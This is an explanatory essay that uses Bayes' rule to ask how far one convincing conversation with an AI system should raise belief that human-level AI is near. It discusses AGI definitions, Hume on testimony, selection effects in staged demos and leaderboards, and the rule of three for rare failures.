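# How a convincing demonstration of adult-level AI should change one's belief that human-level AI is near

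## The thought experiment and what it asks

The convincing demonstration of adult-level AI is a thought experiment about how much one impressive encounter with an AI should change a person's belief about when machines will match humans in general ability.

Someone spends an evening with an AI system she has never used before. She asks about her profession, and it gives more knowledgeable answers than her colleagues would. She tries out an argument she has believed for years, and it finds the weak premise, restates her position better than she had, and explains why it still disagrees. It follows her jokes. It takes her through some mathematics she couldn't understand at school, notices where she gets lost, and tries another explanation. By midnight she thinks it is smarter than anyone she knows. That morning she had thought human-level AI was probably a long way off. How much should the evening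 change her opinion, and does it settle the matter?

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 50% in rain. A person's credence before she takes a piece of evidence into account is her prior, her credence afterwards is her posterior, and the change is an update. This report uses "near" to mean within ten years. Suppose that before the evening she gave a 20% chance to human-level AI being near, and the next morning she gives it 50%. Her update is 30 percentage points. If the evening settles the matter, her posterior should be close to 100%.

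### From an impression to a date

"This is smarter than anyone I know, so human-level AI must be close" contains two inferences. The first is that the system is at least as able as an adult, because it seemed smarter than her friends. The second is that human-level AI is near, because a system is as able as an adult.

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a capable adult can do. If the demonstrated system can do that, human-level AI already exists, and there is no need to forecast when it will arrive. Anyone who still doubts that human-level AI is near must therefore think that the system may be less able than it seemed and that whatever it lacks could take a long time to add.

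A line of arithmetic makes this exact. Let H be the claim that the system is already human-level, N the claim that human-level AI will exist within ten years, and E the experience of the evening. H guarantees N, so

P(N given E) = P(H given E) + P(not H given E) × P(N given E and not H).

If, to use invented numbers, she gives H a credence of 20% after the evening and thinks developers have an even chance of closing the gap within ten years if the system does fall short, her credence in N should be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. A friend who saw the same demonstration might agree about H but give developers only a 20% chance of closing the gap, so his credence in N should be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. The 24-point difference comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely developers are to close the gap within ten years if the system is impressive but not yet human-level.

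The inference about ability also moves from a judgement about conversation, "smarter than anyone I know", to a claim about everything an adult does with their mind, "as able as an adult". The conversational standard is too demanding in one respect, since no ordinary adult can discuss tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese poetry on the same evening, and a capable adult doesn't need to. It also leaves out cognitive work that the evening didn't test. Even her least brilliant friend can train a new colleague over several months, or realise in March that the plan he made in January is failing.

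Lopsided AI systems existed well before chatbots. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) recalled in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not readily apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! but missed a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier would have got right. Neither system could have done its part in the imagined evening, which is why the evening is a harder case than chess.

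### What "human-level" means

The argument so far has used only one of several definitions. Much of the literature uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some writers treat as a synonym for human-level AI and others do not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes AGI as "a family of related concepts" with different strategic implications.

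One group of definitions is based on paid work. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. In the passage Adams and colleagues quote, he wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a collection of special-purpose programs. Expert surveys have often used a similar definition, which requires machines to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

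Another approach is to give AI systems the kinds of test that psychologists give people. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Definition of AGI*, which requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a long history of mental testing. They found GPT-4 and GPT-5 "narrower than well-educated humans overall but far smarter on some specific tasks". Those models are now old, but the uneven pattern of abilities matters more here than the scores, because under this definition great strength in one ability does not make up for a gap in another.

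ARC Prize is an organisation that builds tests on which people do well and machines have tended to do badly. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI in terms of learning, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The same evening provides different evidence under each of these definitions. Someone who thinks in terms of jobs has seen the system do the part of many professions that consists of knowing and explaining things, but has not seen it do a whole job over a working week. A psychologist would give it high marks for knowledge, language and probably reasoning, but would have to leave other abilities unscored. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological definition also does not state whether prompted performance is enough. In the thought experiment all of the performance is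 prompted, since the guest picks the topics, decides when an answer is good enough and asks the next question. On the learning definition, most of what impressed her hardly counts, because it drew on what the system already knew. She would have learned more by inventing a card game and watching how many rounds the system took to play it well.

Under looser definitions, AGI already exists, so the evening adds almost nothing. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature. Daily Nous (2026), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their view that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems are already generally intelligent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived even earlier, "when we started to have language", because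 he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who uses the word his way should say that AGI is already some years old, rather than raise her credence that it is near. At the strict end, the forecasting review lists a definition that no single evening could come close to showing an AI had met, since it demands performance equal to the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

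*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to all of these definitions. Humans differ enormously from one another, so "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. Human competence is also an adaptation to a particular range of tasks, so even a representative human would be no standard of generality. The paper concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define a theoretical property. That seems right as a point about formal theory, but it is only a limited problem here, because many vague words have clear cases. A system that could take over nearly any desk job would be human-level on most of these definitions, and Deep Blue is human-level on none of them. The system in the thought experiment falls between these cases, so whether it counts as human-level can depend on the definition chosen. The definition by cognitive work is close to Nilsson's, but it leaves out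 manual labour and does not require the system to beat the best expert in every field.

### Turing, Goertzel and the AGI toddler

The earliest related thought experiment is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in written conversation. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, restates it as a challenge to the sceptic. He asks what kind of conversation would lead the sceptic to call another person conscious, such as one showing humour, poetry or scientific brilliance, and then supposes that a machine supplies exactly that. The challenge is whether the sceptic can consistently deny to a machine what they grant to a person on the same evidence. It concerns consciousness, whereas the evening concerns what machines can do and when they will reach human level. Aaronson insists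 on keeping such questions apart, since one can hold that machines will match people at every task and still deny that they truly think. A sceptic about machine minds therefore still faces the question of when human-level AI will arrive.

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who led the open-source AI project OpenCog, wanted something like the evening to happen. Goertzel (2010), in *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, put the price of real progress at about $25 million, for 33 people over five years. His bet was that this would yield an "AGI toddler", a robot or an animated figure in a virtual world with a small child's general intelligence. Rich acquaintances were interested but not confident enough to pay. If they asked the AI expert at their local university, Goertzel complained, he would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries off, and they were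 not going to read a 900-page book. So he concluded that the field needed "some amazing demo", an "AGI Sputnik" moment, after the Soviet satellite that made the world take space flight seriously. (LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment*, a wiki entry, traces the phrase to a 2011 interview, but the blog post is from October 2010.)

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, later defined the phrase as a technological achievement that makes the short- to medium-term possibility of useful human-level AGI "broadly evident to the public and policy makers". They conceded that such a moment could turn out "largely illusory" if severe technical bottlenecks lay between it and full human-level AGI, in which case the public would have become much more confident in a false claim. A machine toddler carries this risk because it would prove only that toddler-level AI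 is possible. Sputnik did not, at least for satellites, because it was already in orbit.

A demonstration can also convince an audience without giving it good evidence. Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, warned that researchers who do not specify the system, its tasks and its environment may get "a convincing demonstration" that others will find very hard to repeat or to compare with rival approaches.

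The idea of using a toddler instead of an adult comes from Turing, who suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind. Adams and colleagues used it in a proposed test that places a robot or virtual agent in a preschool with blocks, balls and people to talk to. A three-year-old has little knowledge that is valuable to others, but she can see, move, talk, play, pretend and solve small problems all within an hour, and she will do it better next month. A machine that matched her would be much less impressive than one that matched an adult, but it would still be strong evidence of breadth and of learning. Goertzel thought that getting from there to a prize-winning scientist might not take much longer, since human children do it mostly by growing up and going to school.

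The analogy may fail here. Adams and colleagues cite a warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design meeting some of the requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the rest. People know that toddlers become adults because they have watched it happen countless times, but there would be no such record for the first machine toddler.

An adult-level demonstration, by contrast, displays expertise, which a system might owe to an enormous quantity of text rather than to a general capacity to learn. Joscha Bach, another of the 2012 authors, made a similar complaint about present systems when he told Musser that a truly intelligent machine should not have to devour the entire Internet. But if the adult-level system is as broad as it looks, it has already reached human level. An adult-level demonstration therefore bears first on whether the goal has been reached,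 whereas a toddler-level one, which clearly falls short of an adult, is useful as evidence about the years ahead.

In practice, AI developed expertise before it developed a toddler's abilities. In 2012 Adams and colleagues wrote that the impressive AI systems of the day all lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old. By early 2024 Aaronson judged that GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate mathematics and science courses at top universities, excluding laboratory work.

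### How close the models of late 2026 come

Something close to the imagined evening is now an ordinary experience. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *Welcome to the AGI era*, 2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there" and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test. Astra probably exceeds the system in the story on knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the model has to operate a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets command-line tasks. ARC Prize tested learning directly, with small games that come without instructions.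 Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes and 99.9% when OpenAI's software carried its reasoning forward from one move to the next. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not call it AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Even in November's run of AI results in mathematics and science, human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Sixteen years after he wished for his demonstration, Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. His report that Astra does nothing beyond him leaves open whether it has human-level ability, because a system that could do everything he does would be human-level however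 little it surprised him.

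## How far one experience can move a belief

People can use the same AI system, agree on how good it was, and still come away with very different beliefs about human-level AI. They may disagree about how likely such a system was to exist even if human-level AI were a long way off. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives how far each of those opinions should move a person's belief.

### Bayes' rule

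Suppose the guest started the evening with a 30% credence that human-level AI is near. She also needs to estimate the chance of such an evening if human-level AI is near, say 80%, and the chance if it is not, say 40%. The first estimate is below 100% because human-level AI might arrive in nine years without anyone having a system this good to show her tonight.

Among 1,000 hypothetical guests in her position, human-level AI is near for 300, and 240 of those see a convincing demonstration. It is not near for the other 700, but 280 of them see one anyway. So 520 guests see a convincing demonstration, and human-level AI is near for 240 of them, or 46%. Her credence should therefore rise from 30% to 46%.

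There is a quicker way to do this. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of the evening is 80% divided by 40%, or 2, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 6 to 7, or 46% again. If the chance of such an evening with human-level AI far off were 70% instead of 40%, she should end up at only 33%, and if it were 10%, at 77%.

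The conversation and her astonishment are the same in all three cases. An impressive conversation is evidence that human-level AI is near only to the extent that such conversations would be rare if it were far off. A good card trick also astonishes people, but it hardly changes their beliefs about magic, because they know that card tricks are common in a world without it.

No finite likelihood ratio gives certainty, so "settled" here means a credence of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. To get there from odds of 3 to 7, she needs a likelihood ratio of 231. If the evening had an 80% chance of happening with human-level AI near, it must have had about a 0.35% chance with human-level AI far off. She would have to think that a machine would almost never talk this well if human-level AI were far off. Even a ratio of 231 would take a sceptic who started at 1% only to 70%.

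### What "not near" contains

It is hard to guess directly how likely the evening would be if human-level AI were not near, because "not near" covers several different situations. The guest can estimate each one separately and add up the results.

The evening might have been a trick, with a person typing the answers, or the host might have steered her towards subjects the system handles well. The system's ability might be real but narrow, so that it explains and argues superbly but could not do much of an adult's other work. Or it might cope with most kinds of cognitive task but lack something essential that developers will need decades to supply, perhaps the ability to learn a job over several months. Finally, there might be no system anywhere that can hold such a conversation. The numbers below are invented, but they add up to the 40% used above.

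| If human-level AI is not near | Share of cases | Chance of the evening | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick or selected show | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Real but narrow ability | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Real broad ability, long road ahead | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| No system this good exists | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 40% |

Narrow ability contributes most because it is common among the scenarios in which human-level AI is far off, even though a narrow system has a fair chance of disappointing her. If she had left it out, she would have put the chance of the evening at 16% instead of 40% if human-level AI is far off, and ended up 68% confident that it is near instead of 46%.

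The table also shows where her update comes from. Before the evening, she gave a credence of 28% (40% of 70%) to there being no such system and human-level AI not being near. The evening rules that out, so its 28 points move to the remaining possibilities. About 16 go to human-level AI being near, and the other 12 are shared among the trick, the narrow system and the long road. For instance, her credence that the system has broad ability but a long road ahead rises from about 10% to 16%.

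### The ceiling

If she went back for more evenings, she would probably discover the limits of a narrow system eventually. But brilliant conversation is just as likely under some versions of "not near" as it would be if human-level AI were near, so more of it cannot be evidence against those versions.

Let p be her prior that human-level AI is near, and let q be the share of the "not near" cases that make brilliant conversation at least as likely as "near" does. Before any evidence, the probability of "near" is p and the probability of those stubborn cases is (1 − p)q. Each brilliant evening multiplies the stubborn cases by at least as much as it multiplies "near", so "near" can never gain on them. The best that any number of evenings can do is to eliminate all the other versions of "not near". Her posterior therefore cannot exceed

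p / (p + (1 − p)q).

In the table, the trick and the long road make up 20% of the "not near" cases, so q = 0.2. With p = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.3 / 0.44, or 68%. For the ceiling to reach 99%, she would have to put q below about 0.4%.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed a real case of this kind in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook. In a reported telepathy experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed cards 37,100 times, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Luck would have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, but the report credited her with 9,410. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the posterior probability of telepathy would be a decimal starting with more than a hundred nines. Jaynes remained unconvinced because a recording error, a hidden mirror or a decision to leave out her bad days would explain the score equally well,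 and he thought each of these more probable than telepathy from the start. More correct guesses would only have made him surer that something was wrong with the experiment.

The guest's ceiling is 68%, while Jaynes's ceiling for telepathy was close to zero. Hers is much higher because her prior of 30% is larger than the 14% (20% of 70%) she gives to the stubborn cases.

### Why the second evening is worth less than the first

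If every evening of good conversation were an independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, eight evenings would give a combined ratio of 256, which is more than the 231 she needs.

The multiplication is valid only if the evenings are independent given whether human-level AI is near, and they are not. Suppose she knew that human-level AI was fifty years off, and had still had ten brilliant evenings with this system. She would expect the eleventh to be brilliant too, because she would have learnt from the first ten that the system performs well.

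*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) applies this test to jurors' votes. The classical jury theorem, which goes back to Condorcet, assumes that each juror is right more often than not and that the votes are independent. Under those assumptions, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. But jurors normally look at the same evidence, which can mislead all of them, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Dietrich and List prove that the reliability of a growing jury approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If that probability is 90%, adding jurors will not raise the jury's reliability above 90%. Evenings spent with a single AI system are like jurors who share the same evidence, and so are enthusiastic reports from a million people who have all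 used the same product.

The table gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose each evening is a new draw at the chances listed there, so that a narrow system could fail on any of them. Two good evenings then take her to 50%, whereas independent evidence would have taken her to 63%. Eight take her to 64% instead of 99%. Even 50% and 64% are too high if she keeps returning to the same subjects, because a narrow system that handled them once will handle them again. In that case she stays close to 46%.

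A long run of perfect results can even lower someone's confidence in what it seems to show. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. The model includes a small chance that the line-up is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, a 1% chance of bias means that no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. If the chance of bias is only one in ten thousand, confidence peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. Witnesses in a fair line-up often fail to pick out the guilty suspect, so a long unanimous run suggests that the line-up was biased.

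The same would be true of an AI that never performed badly, if genuine systems sometimes did. She should increasingly suspect that the show is rigged, and her credence should move back towards 30%, since people can rig a show whether or not human-level AI is near.

### What would break the ceiling

To get past the ceiling, she needs an observation that is much less likely in the stubborn cases than if human-level AI were near. The observation she needs depends on the case.

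A trick is the easiest to rule out, because the guest can take control of the demonstration away from the host. When Jaynes and a colleague reported that a new method of signal analysis was orders of magnitude better than the old one, other researchers at first disbelieved them. The two won people over by giving away the software, so that doubters could try it on any data they chose. The guest can likewise bring her own problems and use the system on her own computer, as anyone with an account can do with the leading chatbots of 2026. If this rules out a trick completely, q falls from 20% to 15% and the ceiling rises from 68% to 74%.

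The remaining possibility is that the system has broad ability but human-level AI is still far off. Better conversation can't help rule this out, because such a system would also converse brilliantly. A trial of whatever the system might lack would help. She could give it an unfamiliar job for six months and see whether it learns the work as a new employee would. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of passing if human-level AI is near, and a 5% chance if human-level AI is far off. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and a pass would raise her belief from 74%, the most that any number of conversations could justify, to 97%.

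Varied evidence is also safer than a single spectacular result. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, compares one very strong piece of evidence with ten weaker independent ones that are equally strong when combined. A small doubt about the source of the strong piece can destroy most of its value, but the same kind of doubt does little to the combined value of the ten weaker ones. She might therefore learn more from an AI system doing moderately well in trials at a hospital and a law firm, on different work checked by different people, than from a single dazzling performance.

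### Being there

Someone convinced by the demonstration may object that this reasoning about forecasts doesn't apply to her, because she believes she has already met a human-level AI.

This cannot raise her belief that human-level AI is near above 68%. If she has met a human-level AI, then human-level AI is near, so she also can't be more than 68% confident that she has met one.

She is right, though, that being there is better than hearing about it. The classic discussion of testimony is David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748), which argues that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. If someone tells Hume that a dead man has come back to life, he asks whether it is more likely that the witness is lying or mistaken, or that it really happened, and he rejects the greater miracle.

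In Bayesian terms, Hume was warning against ignoring the prior. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits him with identifying what psychologists now call the base rate fallacy, and illustrates it with a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. If a test for the condition is wrong one time in a thousand, testing a million people will produce about a thousand false positives and one true positive, so a positive result is almost certainly wrong.

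Hume's maxim gives the wrong answer in other cases, however. Millican imagines a newspaper that prints the winning number of a lottery with thousands of tickets and gets it right 99% of the time. Someone who reads that his number won should be 99% confident that it did. By Hume's maxim he should not believe it, since a misprint is far more likely than a win for his ticket. Hume overlooked that a report can be false in many ways, and most misprints would have named somebody else's ticket. Millican therefore revises the maxim to use the probability of a false report of this particular event.

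The revision is useful to the guest. She needs to know how often a system far from human level would produce this particular evening, which is a narrower question than the common one of whether AI systems fool their users. If the system had recited a brilliant speech, there would be many ways to explain it without near-human ability. There are fewer ways to explain how it found the weak premise in an argument she had made up herself.

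Strong evidence loses the most force when it is heard secondhand. Suppose she tells a friend about the evening, and he knows that she would tell such a story 90% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it had not. If the evening itself would have raised his belief that human-level AI is near from 30% to 46%, her report raises it to 43%. If the evening would have raised it to 77%, her report raises it only to 64%. The less likely such an evening was, the larger the share of these stories that are exaggerations. *A defense of Columbo* has a similar calculation, in which a witness who lies one time in six reduces a likelihood ratio from about 13 to less than 4.

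Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, replied to Hume in 1837 that several witnesses can make up for the weakness of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* sets out his argument in odds form. If each witness is more likely to report the event when it happened than when it didn't, and the witnesses are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and enough of them will overcome any prior above zero. The philosopher Arif Ahmed answers in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015) that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the independence this requires. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) says that probably no real case meets the formal requirements. But Ahmed's argument only partly defends Hume because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, Ahmed concedes that dependent witnesses can still overcome a low prior if the value of each additional witness does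 not shrink too quickly. The evenings with the AI can move the belief only so far because their value does shrink too quickly, and falls to nothing once only the stubborn cases are left.

Hume's argument does not apply to what the guest observed herself. Parsons notes in *Hume on Miracles* that Hume considers only claims that rest solely on human testimony and leaves direct public demonstrations aside. Millican thinks first-hand evidence could overturn even a well-established belief about the laws of nature, for example if a person claiming divine authority commanded natural events and they happened as commanded. The guest was in something like this position, since she chose the questions herself.

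But she observed less than she thinks. The Victorian writer Baden Powell distinguished between an extraordinary fact, which witnesses can report, and its cause, about which they can only have an opinion. She can vouch for the answers the system gave, but she is inferring that it gave them because it can do nearly everything an adult can do. Being in the room gave her no special access to the cause. First-hand experience removes the doubt about whether the demonstration happened and, if she controlled the questions, much of the doubt about tricks. It barely reduces the doubts about whether the system's ability is narrow and whether human-level AI is still far off.

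### Extraordinary claims

Sceptics about AI sometimes cite a shorter version of Hume's argument, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, notes that the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying in 1979 but never defined "extraordinary", and that people have since used it to discredit research on scientific anomalies.

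In Bayesian terms, the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence means that a claim with a very low prior needs evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. If a claim starts at one in a million, even a ratio of 231 leaves it below one in four thousand. The saying is true, but it has little force against someone who starts with a 30% belief that human-level AI is near. After the demonstration, she should think it more likely than not if the chance of seeing such a demonstration with human-level AI far off is below 34%. Someone who starts at 1% needs much stronger evidence, since a likelihood ratio of 8 raises his belief only to about 7%. When he calls her claim extraordinary, he is reporting his prior, which he still needs to justify.

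One possible reason for a very low prior is that nothing like human-level AI has ever existed. Hume thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of water freezing reasoned correctly, even though the reports were true. Richard Price, one of Hume's early critics, replied that a miracle falls outside past experience more than it contradicts it. The prince had never observed water in a hard winter, so his experience of liquid water was weak evidence about how water behaves in one. Similarly, a lifetime of machines that could not hold a conversation is weak evidence about a new kind of machine. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that if a lack of precedent made an event maximally improbable, people would have to doubt every spectacular scientific discovery. Novelty can therefore justify a lower prior, but not one so low that no demonstration could overcome it.

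Deming agrees that a claim is not extraordinary just because it is novel or contradicts the consensus. He also holds that extraordinary evidence is just an extraordinarily large number of observations, not a special kind of evidence. But because of the ceiling, a large number of observations is not enough by itself. A thousand conversations with one system can leave her at 68%, whereas a single trial of the missing ability could take her to 97%.

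Jaynes recalls that when the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore, because anyone who knew some mechanics thought it preposterous that stones could fall from the sky. Then in 1803 a meteorite fell at Laigle in France and left fragments that Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists could study. Laplace and most of the others changed their minds. They had heard reports of falling stones for years, but having the stones to examine finally persuaded them.

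## Selected cases, short tests and rare failures

A hidden limitation is a system's weakness that does not appear in the demonstration. It can go unseen because someone chose which cases to show, the test was short, or the failures are rare.

Suppose a strong AI system succeeds at some task 90% of the time and a weak one succeeds 10% of the time. An observer doesn't know which one she is looking at. If she picks one trial at random and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio in favour of the strong system is 90% to 10%, or 9 to 1.

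Now suppose the system's owner runs 20 trials in private and shows her the best one. The strong system is practically certain to succeed at least once. The weak system fails all 20 times with probability 0.9^20, or 12%, so it succeeds at least once with probability 88%. The likelihood ratio is now only 1.14 to 1, so even a genuine success is almost no evidence that the system is strong.

Selection means showing only the successes, or only the tasks on which a system does well, so the viewer can't tell how many failures there were. If the owner had shown her all 20 trials and 18 had succeeded, she could be almost certain she was looking at the strong system.

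She usually won't know whether the owner selected the trial she sees. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is the best of 20 and a 90% chance that it is a random one, the likelihood ratio is 5.1. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the ratio is 1.9. So even a mild suspicion of selection makes a single success much weaker evidence.

Selection can also distort public rankings. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best result. In the paper's simulation, trying 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On the usual rating scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. A company that tests many versions of a weaker model can therefore outrank a competitor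 that submits a single, better model.

### Staged demonstrations

In 2016 Tesla promoted its self-driving technology with a video of a car that seemed to drive itself. Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, described how the company made the video when he testified in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The car had made mistakes on test runs along the route and had crashed into a fence (Fortune, 2023), but Tesla mentioned none of this in the video or in public. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), the video also showed the car stopping at a red light and pulling away at a green one, which the system could not yet do. Elluswamy said the aim was "to portray what was possible to build into the system", but viewers had no way to tell whether they were seeing that or what the car could already do.

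Google's December 2023 video for its Gemini model seemed to show the AI answering spoken questions about live video. Google had actually given it still frames from the footage and typed prompts, as the company confirmed for the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals responded to critics that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that the video was meant to inspire developers (The Decoder, *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo*, 2023). The video could still be misleading even if this is true. Answering a typed question about a still picture is easier than following a live scene, partly because the person who picks the frame has already decided which moment matters.

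Google disclosed its method in a blog post on the day it released the video. The facts about Tesla's video came out about six years after its release, and only because of a lawsuit. The lack of known deception in a recent demonstration is therefore weak evidence that it was fair.

### The robot on stage

Mathewson and Mirowski (2017), in *Improvised Comedy as a Turing Test*, trained a chatbot on the subtitles of about 100,000 films, gave it a humanoid robot as a body, and had it improvise scenes with human actors. Over 30 shows they performed to almost 3,000 people. At some of the shows they deliberately deceived the audience by having a person secretly supply the robot's lines.

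In one version of the game, the performers explained the Turing test, played one scene with the human-controlled robot and another with the real AI, and asked the audience to vote on which was which. Nearly everyone got it right. In the other version, they gave no warning, played only a scene with the human-controlled robot, and asked whether anyone suspected a person was controlling it. About half the audience believed they had watched an AI perform flawlessly.

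Mathewson and Mirowski call these observations anecdotal. The first audience had also been warned and had a real AI for comparison, and either advantage could explain why it did better. In conversations after the shows, audience members, who had come to the theatre expecting to suspend disbelief, confirmed that they had believed a performer who told them an AI was speaking.

A witty robot would no longer make anyone suspect a hidden person, since current models can be witty on their own. But the experiment is also relevant to the evening because skilled improvisers can make any partner look talented, by treating an odd line as if it made sense and building the story around it. The guest may do the same for the AI. When it slightly misses her point, she may rephrase the question, add the missing context or read a vague remark generously, then credit the system with the whole conversation.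 A friend reading the transcript might notice how much she had helped.

### A hundred good answers

A fair test can still be too short. Suppose nobody selects anything and the system answers 100 questions without a mistake. If it fails at a rate f, independently each time, the probability of n answers without a failure is (1 − f)^n. By the usual 95% standard of confidence, she can rule out any failure rate that would give such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate she cannot rule out therefore satisfies

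(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no failures in n trials, the failure rate may still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, after 100 good answers with no failures, it may still be as high as about 3%.

A 3% failure rate is hardly noticeable in conversation, but much adult work consists of steps that depend on earlier ones. If one uncorrected error ruins the result, a system that fails on 3% of steps will complete a 100-step task with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%.

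The 3% is the highest failure rate that the test doesn't rule out, and the true rate may be much lower. Suppose that before the test she thought every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. A formula due to Laplace then gives a probability of 101/201, or about one half, that the next 100 answers will also be free of mistakes. That is much better than 5%, but probably worse than she would have guessed after a hundred perfect answers. A system that notices and repairs its own errors would do better than these figures suggest.

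All this assumes that she notices every failure. If she catches only half of them, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6% after 100 answers that all seemed good. She may catch far fewer in subjects she doesn't know, such as the mathematics she couldn't understand at school.

A hundred good answers are reasonably strong evidence against frequent failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. They favour a perfect system over one that fails 3% of the time by 21 to 1, over one that fails 1% of the time by less than 3 to 1, and over one that fails 0.1% of the time by only 1.1 to 1.

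### A perfect ride and the decade after it

A friend at the Google project that later became Waymo took Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, for a ride in a self-driving car. In a talk quoted by Electrek (2025), Karpathy dates the ride to 2013 and describes about 30 minutes on the streets and highways of Palo Alto with "zero intervention". In October 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that after this perfect drive he had thought the technology was very close. Thousands of cars were driving without anyone at the wheel only after roughly another decade. Carnegie Mellon University had already shown a truck driving itself in 1986, 27 years before Karpathy's ride.

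If Karpathy's perfect ride covered 15 miles, the rule of three allows a failure rate as high as one every five miles. Patel put the human rate at about one mistake every 400,000 miles, so the ride didn't rule out a car that failed about 80,000 times as often as a human driver.

Karpathy calls the work of closing such a gap a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. In his experience each nine takes about as much work as the one before, although it removes only a tenth as many failures. He thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. Reducing failures by a factor of 80,000 takes almost five nines, which would take about eight to twelve years at that pace. This matches what happened partly by luck, because the calculation starts from the least reliable car consistent with the ride.

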